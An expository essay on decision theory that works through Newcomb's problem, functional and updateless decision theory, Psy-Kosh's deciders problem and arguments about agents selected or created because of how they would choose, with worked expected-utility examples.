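# When an Agent's Chance of Being Selected or Simulated Matters More Than What Its Action Brings About

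## Background: predictors, copies and four ways to decide

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program. In most problems, the agent already faces a set of options, and the theory ranks them. In a smaller family of problems, another party predicts how the agent would choose and uses that prediction to decide whether to create the agent, simulate it, or offer it the choice. An act can then have a worse outcome than the alternative and still belong to the better plan, because the other party more often picks agents inclined towards that act. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take such an act, and their disagreement grew out of an older one about Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses whether to take one box or two.

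### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor is a being or process that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The predictor has since gone away, and the agent knows all of this.

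| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The agent's choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so the agent evaluates both acts using the same probability *q* that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

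Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it. Here the probability that the box is full differs between the two acts, because each act is evidence about the forecast. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while two-boxing has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. With these sums, it would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%.

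Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer, but they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They sometimes also concede that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while maintaining that the act of one-boxing is still irrational given the circumstances at the time of the choice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

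A decision problem can be rigged to favour a silly rule. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards only agents that pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she pays for the choice she foresees, whatever method produced it, so any agent can collect by predictably taking one box. This answers the charge of unfairness but doesn't establish that one-boxing is rational, because a causal theorist can call the game fair and still point out that taking both boxes would have earned the agent an extra $1,000.

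### Copies and functional decision theory

An agent and her psychological twin are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice replacing the prediction. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects, because her choice can't affect her twin's and defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000.

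The twin is a copy of the agent, meaning a process that makes the same choice as the agent because it runs the same decision procedure on the same information. Two strangers who both cooperate are not copies if their choices match only by coincidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in copies of her, and everywhere somebody predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but the answers must match as long as both work. So when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she imagines the forecast changing to match. She gets the same expected payoffs as EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box.

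FDT and EDT disagree when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's decision procedure. The standard case is an imaginary world in which smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under the plain form of EDT, the agent should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, the agent should smoke, because smoking doesn't affect whether the lesion is there. Some defenders of EDT say the agent should smoke under EDT too, because an agent who already feels the craving has that evidence and smoking adds none. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes the three theories by which non-causal correlations count: none in CDT, all in EDT, and in FDT only those that would change if the agent's algorithm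 gave a different output.

This selectiveness creates a problem, because FDT asks the agent to consider what would follow if its procedure had given a different output. A procedure that in fact outputs "one box" could not have output anything else on that input, any more than the sum could have come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. MacAskill considers the gap serious enough to call FDT "a promissory note".

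### Policies, ex ante and ex post

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation it might face. In the standard Newcomb's problem there is only one situation, so choosing a policy and choosing an act come to the same thing. They separate if both boxes are transparent, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher. The predictor now fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent may see a full box or an empty one, and for each sight a policy names an act. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these expected values:

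| On seeing the second box full | On seeing it empty | Expected value before looking |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only the second box | Take only the second box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only the second box | $10,010 |

Judging a choice ex ante means judging it before the agent learns which situation it is in, including whether anyone has selected it. Judging it ex post means judging it with that knowledge. Ex ante, a policy of leaving the $1,000 beside a full box yields about $979,000 more than a policy of taking both boxes. Ex post, with the million in plain sight, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 against $1,000,000. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes here. EDT recommended one-boxing in the original problem because one-boxing was evidence that the box was full, but an agent who can see the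 million already knows that.

Updateless choice means following the policy that was best ex ante, even after learning facts that make another act look better. When both boxes are transparent, an updateless agent leaves the $1,000. So does an FDT agent, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT compares whole policies instead of single acts. The two ideas are still distinct, because updateless choice settles which information the agent should reason from but leaves open whether it should then count causes, evidence or the outputs of its procedure. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about whether to judge an act from before or after the agent learns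 what the boxes contain.

The ex ante view must also specify a time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines the view by what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, time. Suppose the predictor in the original problem reads the agent's DNA at birth. A causal reasoner offered a binding commitment at the age of twenty would still commit to two-boxing, because the predictor has already read the DNA. Causal reasoning favours one-boxing only from a standpoint before the reading. The paper avoids this difficulty by assessing policies evidentially, which makes one-boxing best ex ante however the predictor works.

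### How a predictor might work

The most direct way to predict an agent's choice is to run a copy of the agent. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor has no other method. An agent could base its choice on anything, such as whether some words it remembers from summer camp have an odd total number of letters, so a predictor that always gets the boxes right must be able to predict everything else about the agent too. Aaronson concludes that the predictor's model is another instance of the agent, and that the agent cannot tell which of the two it is. (Belief about which person, copy or moment one is is called self-locating belief.) A commenter on his post objected that predicting one choice might require modelling only a small part of a brain. Nate Soares makes this objection concrete with a weaker predictor called Omicron,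 who cannot predict what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily predict whether you will one-box. Omicron models only your procedure for one simple problem. Most people would not base their choice on camp memories, so Omicron's method looks sufficient for them, and its model still meets the definition of a copy.

A predictor may also inspect an agent's design. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a god named Prometheus examines blueprints for human embryos and judges from each whether the grown person would take one box or both. How close this comes to running a copy depends on how he uses the blueprint. Working out step by step how the person would reason is almost the same as running the person's decision procedure, whereas looking for a gene that one-boxers tend to carry relies only on a statistical correlation.

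A predictor can also use statistics on similar agents, without modeling the individual. MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, and that the predictor bases its forecast on nationality. No part of this process resembles the agent's reasoning, so FDT should treat the link between choice and forecast as mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill counts this against FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor works. The objection is weaker when the agent knows the method. If a Scot knows that the predictor looked only at her passport, she learns nothing more about the forecast from her choice, so EDT has no reason to one-box either. The objection keeps its force when the agent knows only that the forecasts tend to be correct. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a predictor.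 If one turns the first into the second in tiny steps, FDT must change its advice at some step, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

### Selection to exist, to run and to choose

In the standard Newcomb's problem, the forecast affects what is in the box, and every agent gets to choose. Selection occurs when the forecast also affects whether an agent gets to choose.

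An agent can exist because of a prediction about what it will choose. Prometheus looks at blueprints for possible people and creates only those he expects to take one box, so most of the two-boxers he considers never exist.

The forecast can also determine whether an agent is run as a simulation. Aaronson's predictor simulates everyone who comes to the table, so an agent's chance of being simulated does not depend on what it would do. The chance does depend on this if the simulator is selective, for instance because computing time is scarce and she uses it only on agents whose answers she can use. One reason to be selective is acausal trade, in which two agents that cannot interact each serve the other's aims because each expects the other to do the same.

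A forecast can also determine whether an existing agent faces a given choice. Yudkowsky and Soares use a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a ride to the city in return for $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an agent following CDT or EDT would not pay. Such agents seldom get the ride, so most of those who reach the city pay. Being selected can also be unwelcome, as when a blackmailer threatens only the people he expects to pay.

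The cases also differ in what happens to an agent that the predictor passes over. The hitchhiker dies, the blackmailer leaves the stubborn neighbour alone, and the person described in the unused blueprint never exists.

Suppose an engineer designs machines that earn money. She examines each design beforehand and builds only the machines she expects to hand over half of their earnings. Once a machine is running, she has no way to collect. One of her machines has just earned $100, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. It will have $50 if it shares and $100 if it keeps everything, and neither choice can undo its construction. She never built most of the designs that would have kept everything, so those designs earn nothing. Does the machine have a reason to share, given that it has already been built?

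## How the chance of being selected enters expected utility

Before the engineer looks at a design, how much money the machine will end up with depends on how likely she is to build it and how much it keeps once built. Both depend on the machine's policy, and both fit into an ordinary expected-utility sum.

### The value of a policy

For a policy a, the selection probability p(a) is the chance that someone creates, runs or simulates an agent with that policy, or puts it in front of the choice. The action payoff u(a) is what the agent gets, by its own values, once someone has selected it and it acts. The non-selection value u0 is how good the outcome is, by the agent's own values, if nobody selects it. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives the policy's ex ante value:

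V(a) = p(a)u(a) + (1 − p(a))u0

The same sum can be written as V(a) = u0 + p(a)[u(a) − u0]. The agent starts from u0 and has a chance p(a) of gaining the difference between being selected and not. Every policy starts from the same u0, so policy a beats policy b exactly when

p(a)[u(a) − u0] > p(b)[u(b) − u0]

Suppose the engineer now wants $40 of each machine's $100 instead of $50, and her inspections are sometimes wrong. She builds 90% of the designs that would share and 30% of those that would keep everything. A design she rejects might earn nothing, or a rival firm might build it and let it keep $50.

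| Policy | p | u | V if u0 = 0 | V if u0 = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share $40 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Keep everything | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 65 |

Sharing is the better policy if rejected designs earn nothing but the worse one if they earn $50, even though the engineer's behaviour and the payoffs of the two acts are the same in both cases. When rejected designs earn $50, being built adds only $10 for a machine that shares, compared with $50 for one that doesn't. The expected gain from sharing is therefore 90% of $10, or $9, which is less than the 30% of $50, or $15, expected from not sharing. The two policies tie when the payoff to a rejected design, u0, equals [p(a)u(a) − p(b)u(b)] / [p(a) − p(b)], which is 24/0.6 = 40 in this example.

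The threshold can also be written as a comparison of ratios. If being selected is better than not being selected under both policies, the policy with less utility once selected, a, has the higher expected utility when the ratio of selection probabilities, p(a)/p(b), is greater than the ratio of gains from selection, [u(b) − u0]/[u(a) − u0]. A sharing machine is three times as likely to be built as a keeping machine. With u0 at 0, a keeping machine gains 1.67 times as much from being built as a sharing machine does, so sharing has the higher expected utility. With u0 at 50, it gains five times as much, so keeping has the higher expected utility.

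Parfit's hitchhiker is an extreme case. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. Refusing is worth −$990,000, because a refuser is rescued without paying the $1,000 only in the 1% of cases where the driver misjudges her.

If being selected leaves the agent worse off, u(a) is below u0, and a higher selection probability lowers expected utility. Suppose a blackmailer demands $400 from people who have $1,000 and does $700 of damage to anyone who refuses. He threatens 90% of those who would pay and 10% of those who would not. A policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $640, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.1 × $300 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $930. Refusing is therefore the better policy, even though someone who has already been threatened ends up with $300 less by refusing than by paying.

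Decision theories interpret p(a) differently. In EDT, it is the probability of selection given that the agent has the policy. In FDT, it is the probability of selection that would result from setting the output of the agent's decision procedure to that policy. A CDT agent can treat p(a) as varying with its policy only from a standpoint before the forecast. V(a) is an ex ante value, and it is a separate question whether an agent that already knows it was selected should still act on that value.

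### Policies that vary by degrees

A machine could hand over any amount, not just $40 or nothing. Let x be the amount, so that p and u are both functions of x. Differentiating V gives

V′(x) = p′(x)[u(x) − u0] + p(x)u′(x)

The selection term, p′(u − u0), is the change in the chance of selection multiplied by what selection is worth. The action term, pu′, is the change in the payoff multiplied by the chance that the agent receives it. When handing over more raises p and lowers u, the terms have opposite signs, and handing over more increases expected utility as long as the selection term is larger in size. If selection is worth having, dividing both terms by p(u − u0) turns that condition into p′/p > −u′/(u − u0), which means that the percentage rise in the chance of selection must exceed the percentage fall in what selection is worth.

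Suppose the engineer builds a design with a probability equal to the percentage of $100 it would share, so that p = x/100 and u = 100 − x, and rejected designs earn nothing. For a machine that would share $20, sharing one more dollar adds about 80 cents to expected utility through selection and costs about 20 cents through the action. At $80, it adds about 20 cents and costs about 80 cents. The best policy is to share $50, which has an expected value of $25 before selection. If rejected designs earn $50 instead, the best policy is to share $25, and a machine that would share more than $50 is better off rejected because it would keep less than $50 if built.

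The action term is small when p is small. An agent that is rarely selected loses very little expected utility by promising more, because it will seldom have to deliver. As p approaches 1, the agent can raise its chance of selection only slightly, and it will have to deliver any further concession almost every time.

The derivative doesn't help when the selector uses a sharp cut-off. If the engineer reads designs perfectly and builds only those that would hand over at least $40, then p jumps from 0 to 1 at $40 and is flat everywhere else, so the selection term is zero away from the jump. Below $40 the action term is also zero, because the engineer never builds those machines, so a small change in the amount makes no difference. Above $40 a small change raises expected utility only if it reduces the amount. Finding the gain from reaching the cut-off requires comparing expected utility on either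 side of the jump. With u0 at 0, the best policy is to hand over exactly $40.

### When the policy makes no difference to selection

If the chance of selection, p, is the same for every policy, it cancels from the comparison, and policy a is better than policy b whenever u(a) > u(b). This is true of Aaronson's predictor, who simulates everyone who comes to the table, and of a lottery that decides which of a hundred identical machines to switch on. Even if p is tiny, a lone agent ranks its policies as it would if selection were certain.

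Being selected can still give the agent evidence about the world. If the engineer builds more machines in good years, a machine that finds itself running should think a good year more likely. For a lone agent, this update doesn't change how policies rank. Before the update, each kind of year is weighted by its probability times the chance of selection in it. The update divides these weights by the overall chance of selection, which is the same for every policy.

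When p does depend on the policy, the update divides each policy's expected payoff by a different number, which can change their ranking. A running machine that conditions on having been built divides the $54 it expected from sharing by 0.9 and the $30 it expected from keeping by 0.3. The results are $60 and $100, so keeping now ranks higher, because the calculation no longer includes how each policy affects the machine's chance of being built.

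Even with p fixed, the update is safe only if the agent's policy has no bearing on what happens when someone else is selected. This condition holds by definition for a lone agent, but it can fail when several people reason alike.

### Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists, or from one's position among other observers. Yudkowsky had posed a puzzle of this kind in which copies of one person wake in green or red rooms. A LessWrong commenter called Psy-Kosh asked whether the copying mattered and, in the thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people, who may agree on a strategy beforehand. A coin toss selects one of two buckets, one with 18 green marbles and 2 red, the other with 2 green and 18 red. Each person draws a marble, and everyone who draws green must vote on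 a bet whose outcome depends on whether they all vote the same way. Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems looked equivalent, and that anyone holding a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is the mostly green one.

People usually discuss the version in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*, another LessWrong post. Ten people all want a charity to receive as much money as possible. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On tails he makes nine of them "deciders", and on heads he makes one of them a decider, at random. He tells each person only whether she is a decider, then asks each decider to answer yes or no. If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Otherwise the donations are as follows.

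| | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) | Expected, before the toss | Expected, given that one is a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deciders say yes | $1,000 | $100 | $550 | $910 |
| All deciders say no | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, the group should agree to say no. The organiser then tells one of them that she is a decider. She had a 90% chance of being a decider if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads, so by Bayes' rule the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails. If everyone reasons as she does, saying yes is now worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Every decider can make the same calculation, so they all say yes, and over many rounds the charity averages $550 instead of the $700 it could have had.

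Nobody's answer affects who becomes a decider, and each person's chance p of becoming one is 0.5 under either policy. Even so, p does not cancel, because the non-selection value depends on the policy. When she is not a decider, other people are, and they follow the same policy. In those rounds the coin is 90% likely to have landed heads, and the expected value of a yes policy is 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Her full sum for yes is therefore 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $190 = $550. The $910 is a correct average over the rounds in which she decides, but it is the wrong figure for judging a policy that all ten people share, since the policy also applies in the rounds when she does not decide.

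The same mistake can also be seen as double counting across the group. If each of the ten adds up the rounds in which she decides, together they count every tails toss nine times and every heads toss once, though each toss produces a single donation. A commenter on the post proposed dividing each donation among the deciders. Yes is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to a decider, and no is worth $70 + $70 = $140. These are the ex ante figures of $550 and $700 divided by five, the average number of deciders. The division gives the right ranking here because it undoes the ninefold counting. It would be hard to defend as a general principle about responsibility, because a decider wants money for the charity, and the charity doesn't get less when more people take part in the decision.

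The 90% belief is well calibrated, although some commenters thought it was the error. After either toss, nine of the ten people guess the coin correctly from their own status. Another commenter pointed out that the problem is which of them gets to act on the belief. On heads, the only decider is the one person who guesses wrong.

In another variation from the comments, an outsider answers for the group instead of the deciders. She first opens one door at random and sees whether the person behind it is a decider. She should say yes if she finds a decider and no if she doesn't. This plan is worth 0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805, which is more than she would get for the group by always saying no. She makes the same observation as a decider, but she can act on either result. The ten people cannot, because those who learn that they are not deciders have no vote. The outsider would also lose her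 advantage if a host who knew everyone's status always opened a decider's door for her.

Several commenters objected to the $910 because a decider cannot count on the others to say yes. CDT treats the problem this way, taking the other answers as given. If she is sure that any other deciders will say yes, then yes is worth $910 to her and no is worth $70, because on tails her no would spoil the vote. If she is sure that they will say no, yes is worth $10 and no is worth $700. So CDT recommends whichever answer she expects from the rest, and both unanimous yes and unanimous no are stable. Comparing $910 with $700 requires her to treat the other answers as moving with her own, as EDT does, and to update on being a decider. An EDT agent who updates therefore says yes.

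This result doesn't settle what she should believe. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that two common rules for self-locating belief have their own epistemic grounds, and that fitting poorly with EDT is no argument against them. The post grants that one might still reject such updates because they make no epistemic sense. That objection is hard to make in the deciders problem, where the update uses only Bayes' rule and a fair coin, so the dispute has to be about whether the 90% should affect her choice.

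### Updateless choice and anthropic decision theory

An updateless agent can believe that the coin is 90% likely to have landed tails and still say no. *SUDT*, a LessWrong post on "simple updateless decision theory", sets out the procedure. The procedure starts with a list of the possible worlds and their prior probabilities, the situations in which someone must choose, and the acts available in each situation. Each world and policy together determine an outcome, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected utility under the prior probabilities. The procedure has no updating step, so the $910 figure does not enter the calculation.

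The post applies this to a harsher version of the deciders problem. A powerful being gathers a million people and tosses a coin with one chance in 1,000 of landing heads. On heads it asks all of them to choose H or T, and on tails it asks one person at random. Humanity survives if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the one person chooses T. Anyone who is asked should be about 99.9% confident of heads, because the million-to-one odds against being picked on tails outweigh the prior odds of 999 to 1 against heads. Yet humanity survives with probability 0.001 if everyone's policy is H, and with probability 0.999 if it is T. If n people would choose T, where n is at least one, the chance of survival is 0.999 × n/1,000,000, which is highest when all of them would.

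The argument for T is that a person's reasoning has effects even in worlds where she isn't asked, because whoever is asked reasons the same way and reaches the same answer. A causal theorist will not accept that the person's choice has this effect, but can agree that if the million people could commit themselves beforehand, they should commit to T.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, bases a theory on the link between people's answers. He defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both answer alike". A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when the agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will answer alike" is self-confirming, but "we will answer differently" is not, because identical agents who believed it would reason in the same way and give the same answer. An agent following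 anthropic decision theory (ADT) adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities that an outsider would assign to each world, without adjusting them for its own existence or position.

Armstrong doesn't discuss the deciders, but his theory extends easily to them. The linking "all deciders answer alike" is true if each of the ten would adopt it. An outsider gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, so the expected value is $550 for "yes" and $700 for "no". This calculation leaves out the organiser's message, even though the message is ordinary evidence that an outsider could learn too. Armstrong's principle of consistency over time gives the same answer without this omission. Under that principle, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her later self will have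 forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. The ten people forget nothing and want the same thing throughout, so they can commit to "no" before the toss and keep to it.

Armstrong defends ADT on the practical ground that agents who follow it secure certain gains, and he doesn't present it as the ideal decision theory. The linking holds only among agents who would all adopt it, and a decider in a group of causal reasoners would gain nothing by adopting it alone. When agents want different things, several self-confirming linkings may exist that favour different parties. The agents then need a way to divide the gains, which Armstrong leaves out of the theory.

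### Three readings of u0

In many problems u0 is a value on the agent's own scale, so the formula applies directly. The hitchhiker can compare dying in the desert with paying $1,000, and a machine that can fall back on a rival firm gets $50 if it is rejected. Adding the same amount to u(a), u(b) and u0 changes every policy's value equally, so the ranking stays the same. Changing u0 alone can reverse the ranking, as it did when the rejected designs earned $50 instead of nothing. It is therefore safe to set u0 to zero for convenience only if the other payoffs are measured from the same zero.

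Alternatively, u0 may be the value of whoever runs in the agent's place. The deciders problem is a case of this, because the people who do decide carry out the policy of those who don't. The constant u0 has to give way to a quantity r(a), which can vary with the policy:

V(a) = p(a)u(a) + (1 − p(a))r(a)

Suppose the engineer always runs exactly one machine, and her machines care how much money the running machine ends up with, whichever machine it is. If the stand-in always shares, r is $60. Sharing is then worth $60, and keeping is worth 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $60 = $72. If the stand-in has the same policy as the machine it replaces, r(a) equals u(a), and V(a) reduces to u(a) whatever the selection probabilities are. An agent that can count on an equally good substitute has no reason to make sacrifices to be selected.

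How much the stand-in matters depends partly on the agent's values, and Armstrong gives an example in which those values affect how much a bet is worth. A coin toss determines how many people exist. On tails, two people exist, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are alike in everything but name. On heads, only one exists, who is equally likely to be either. Everyone who exists can pay X for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Beauty exists with probability 3/4 regardless of what she would do, and she cares nothing for Snow White when both exist. This leaves open how she values the world in which only Snow White exists.

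| What Beauty values | Worth of buying when only Snow White exists | Expected value of buying | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herself alone | 0 | 1/2 − 3X/4 | £2/3 |
| Herself, or whoever exists in her place | −X | 1/2 − X | £1/2 |

The two Beauties give the coin the same odds and expect the same linked decisions. They are willing to pay different prices only because one counts her replacement's loss and the other doesn't.

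It is also possible that u0 has no comparable value. The first of the two Beauties assigns zero to the world where she doesn't exist, but a footnote by Armstrong raises a doubt about doing so. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in society one will be. Armstrong finds it unclear whether this can extend to not knowing whether one exists. If it can't, and never existing has no value for an agent, not even zero, then (1 − p(a))u0 is undefined and so is V(a). One can drop the term and compare only the outcomes in which the agent exists, by comparing u(a) with u(b), or try a range of numbers for u0 and check whether the ranking stays the same. For the machines, it stays the same only if the whole range is above $40 or the whole range is below it.

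A commenter on *SUDT* suggested, as a compromise, that an agent that doesn't care about worlds it is absent from give them all the same constant value. For a lone agent whose chance of selection is fixed, this has the same effect as updating, whatever the constant is. Someone replied that the constant does matter once the agent's decision determines whether it exists, and that the idea of updating doesn't determine its value. Under the formula, an agent that can bring about its own creation should do so whenever u(a) is above u0, so someone has to specify u0.

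The engineer's machine cares only about how much money it ends up with. If she never builds it, we can count its holdings as $0, which makes sharing worth $54 and keeping worth $30. But we can also say that an unbuilt machine has no holdings to count, which leaves only the $60 from sharing and the $100 from keeping to compare. The choice depends on whether never existing can be worse for someone than existing, and we can't apply the formula until we answer that question.

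## Agents created because of how they would choose

*You're in Newcomb's Box* applies this question to a person instead of a machine in its Prometheus story. Omega, a trustworthy being, shows you two boxes that each hold $100. You may take both or only Box B, and your choice will have no other consequences. Omega then tells you that Prometheus created you from his blueprints because he expected you to take only Box B in exactly this situation. His forecasts were very good but not perfect.

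Let E be what existing is worth to you in dollars, leaving aside the boxes, and let never existing be worth 0. Suppose Prometheus creates 99% of the people who would take one box and 1% of those who would take both. A policy of taking one box is then worth 0.99(E + 100) and a policy of taking both is worth 0.01(E + 200), so taking one is the better plan whenever E exceeds about −$99. Less accurate forecasts raise the threshold:

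| Chance of creation if you would take one box | Chance if you would take both | Taking one box is the better plan if E exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | $2,350 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | $100 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | $0 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | −$87.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −$98.98 |

Existence plays the same role here as the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Even if Prometheus predicts only slightly better than chance, taking one box is the better plan for anyone who values her life at more than $2,350. If his predictions are accurate, the threshold falls below zero, because the $100 can make a life that is slightly worse than not existing slightly better than not existing.

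The argument for taking one box has four premises:

1. Prometheus's forecast and your choice depend on the same decision procedure.
2. So if you had been disposed to take both boxes, you would probably not exist.
3. Not existing would be worse by your values.
4. You should count this although you know that you exist.

People who take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem will deny that you should give weight to a possibility you know did not happen. People who leave the $1,000 behind accept that you should, and for them the right choice in a creation case depends on whether the prediction tracks their reasoning and on how they rank existing against never existing.

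### Evolution as a creator

HonoreDB, who wrote the post, then considered evolution by natural selection, a creator that makes no predictions. The post calls it Azathoth, after a mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories. We say that a knife has a handle so that we can hold it, and that we have eyebrows to keep rain out of our eyes, as if the later use explained the earlier design. Strictly, the design is explained by an earlier process that tends to produce useful designs. HonoreDB argues that anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem already explains an earlier event by a later choice in this way, and should therefore accept that she exists because she will have many children.

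If that is right, she has a reason to have as many descendants as she can, by cheating or violence where those would work. The post recommends weighing a lower chance of having existed against everything else she values, which means making some sacrifices but not all. HonoreDB didn't want anyone to live by this and ended the essay by asking readers to refute it.

How large a sacrifice is worth making depends on how much the chance of existing varies with the policy. Suppose that having as many children as possible would reduce the value of your life by a tenth. That policy is better only if people who have it are at least 11% more likely to exist than people who don't.

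Most commenters thought the difference was zero. Evolution contains no model of you and nothing that resembles your reasoning. You exist because your ancestors reproduced, and they had all done so before you chose anything. Many people never have children yet exist, and in many species most individuals die without offspring. On this view, your chance of existing is the same under every policy, so it cancels out when you compare policies.

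The post anticipates part of this reply. HonoreDB answers the objection that nobody can bargain with a mindless process by saying that you would still take one box if Omega told you that a physical law determined whether it was filled. In the comments, HonoreDB added a predictor with no model of you. Omega picks the past player who most reminds him of you and fills the box if and only if that player took one box. If you and the earlier player choose alike 95% of the time, one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000, the same as with an ordinary predictor who is right 95% of the time.

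A commenter who went through this arithmetic argued that the case of parents is different. Your parents are the earlier players, and since you exist, you know that they "one-boxed" by having a child. The box is therefore full whatever you do, and the 5% of people who don't follow their parents' example lose nothing. HonoreDB replied that the same reasoning would justify taking both boxes in any transparent version of Newcomb's problem. I think this reply succeeds, because the commenter's argument works only for someone who already treats the known fact of her existence as decisive.

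A stronger objection is that your ancestors reasoned differently. None of them had heard of a bargain with evolution, so none had children to keep their side of it. Someone who has children for that reason is following a different decision procedure from theirs, so she can infer little about their choices from her own. One commenter granted that you might have slight influence of this kind when you act on considerations simple enough for your ancestors to have shared, but noted that it shrinks as you learn more about why they acted as they did.

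Another commenter described a planet on which the argument would work. Conditions there stay almost unchanged for a huge number of generations, and only spores survive from one generation to the next, so nobody can leave a message for the future. Each generation considers the argument afresh and reasons as the last one did. A further comment suggested that the argument could start to apply to distant descendants on Earth if enough people acted on it for long enough to affect who was born, though the first generations to do so would be acting on a mistake.

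### The comparison with the smoking lesion

Some commenters held that the evolution case has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Acting virtuously against your evolved drives corresponds to smoking, genes that favour such virtue correspond to the lesion, and having had a smaller chance of being born corresponds to the cancer. Virtuous conduct may be evidence that you carry the genes, but it doesn't give them to you. So any theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem can also recommend ignoring Azathoth.

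FDT is such a theory, and so is its predecessor, timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky writes in *Timeless Decision Theory* that the earlier theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, a case built like the smoking lesion. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* explains the difference as some defenders of EDT do, by arguing that the agent already knows from her craving that she has the gene, so her decision adds no evidence. In the same way, a person who feels little wish for children can get all the available evidence about her genes from that feeling, whatever she then decides.

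One commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that genes can affect how people decide as well as what they crave. Suppose a gene G shapes decisions about reproduction. If G led its carriers to decide against children, your ancestors who carried it would have had none, and you would not exist. If deciding means setting the output of a procedure that G built, your decision also sets theirs. The reply was that the ancestors who carried G did reproduce.

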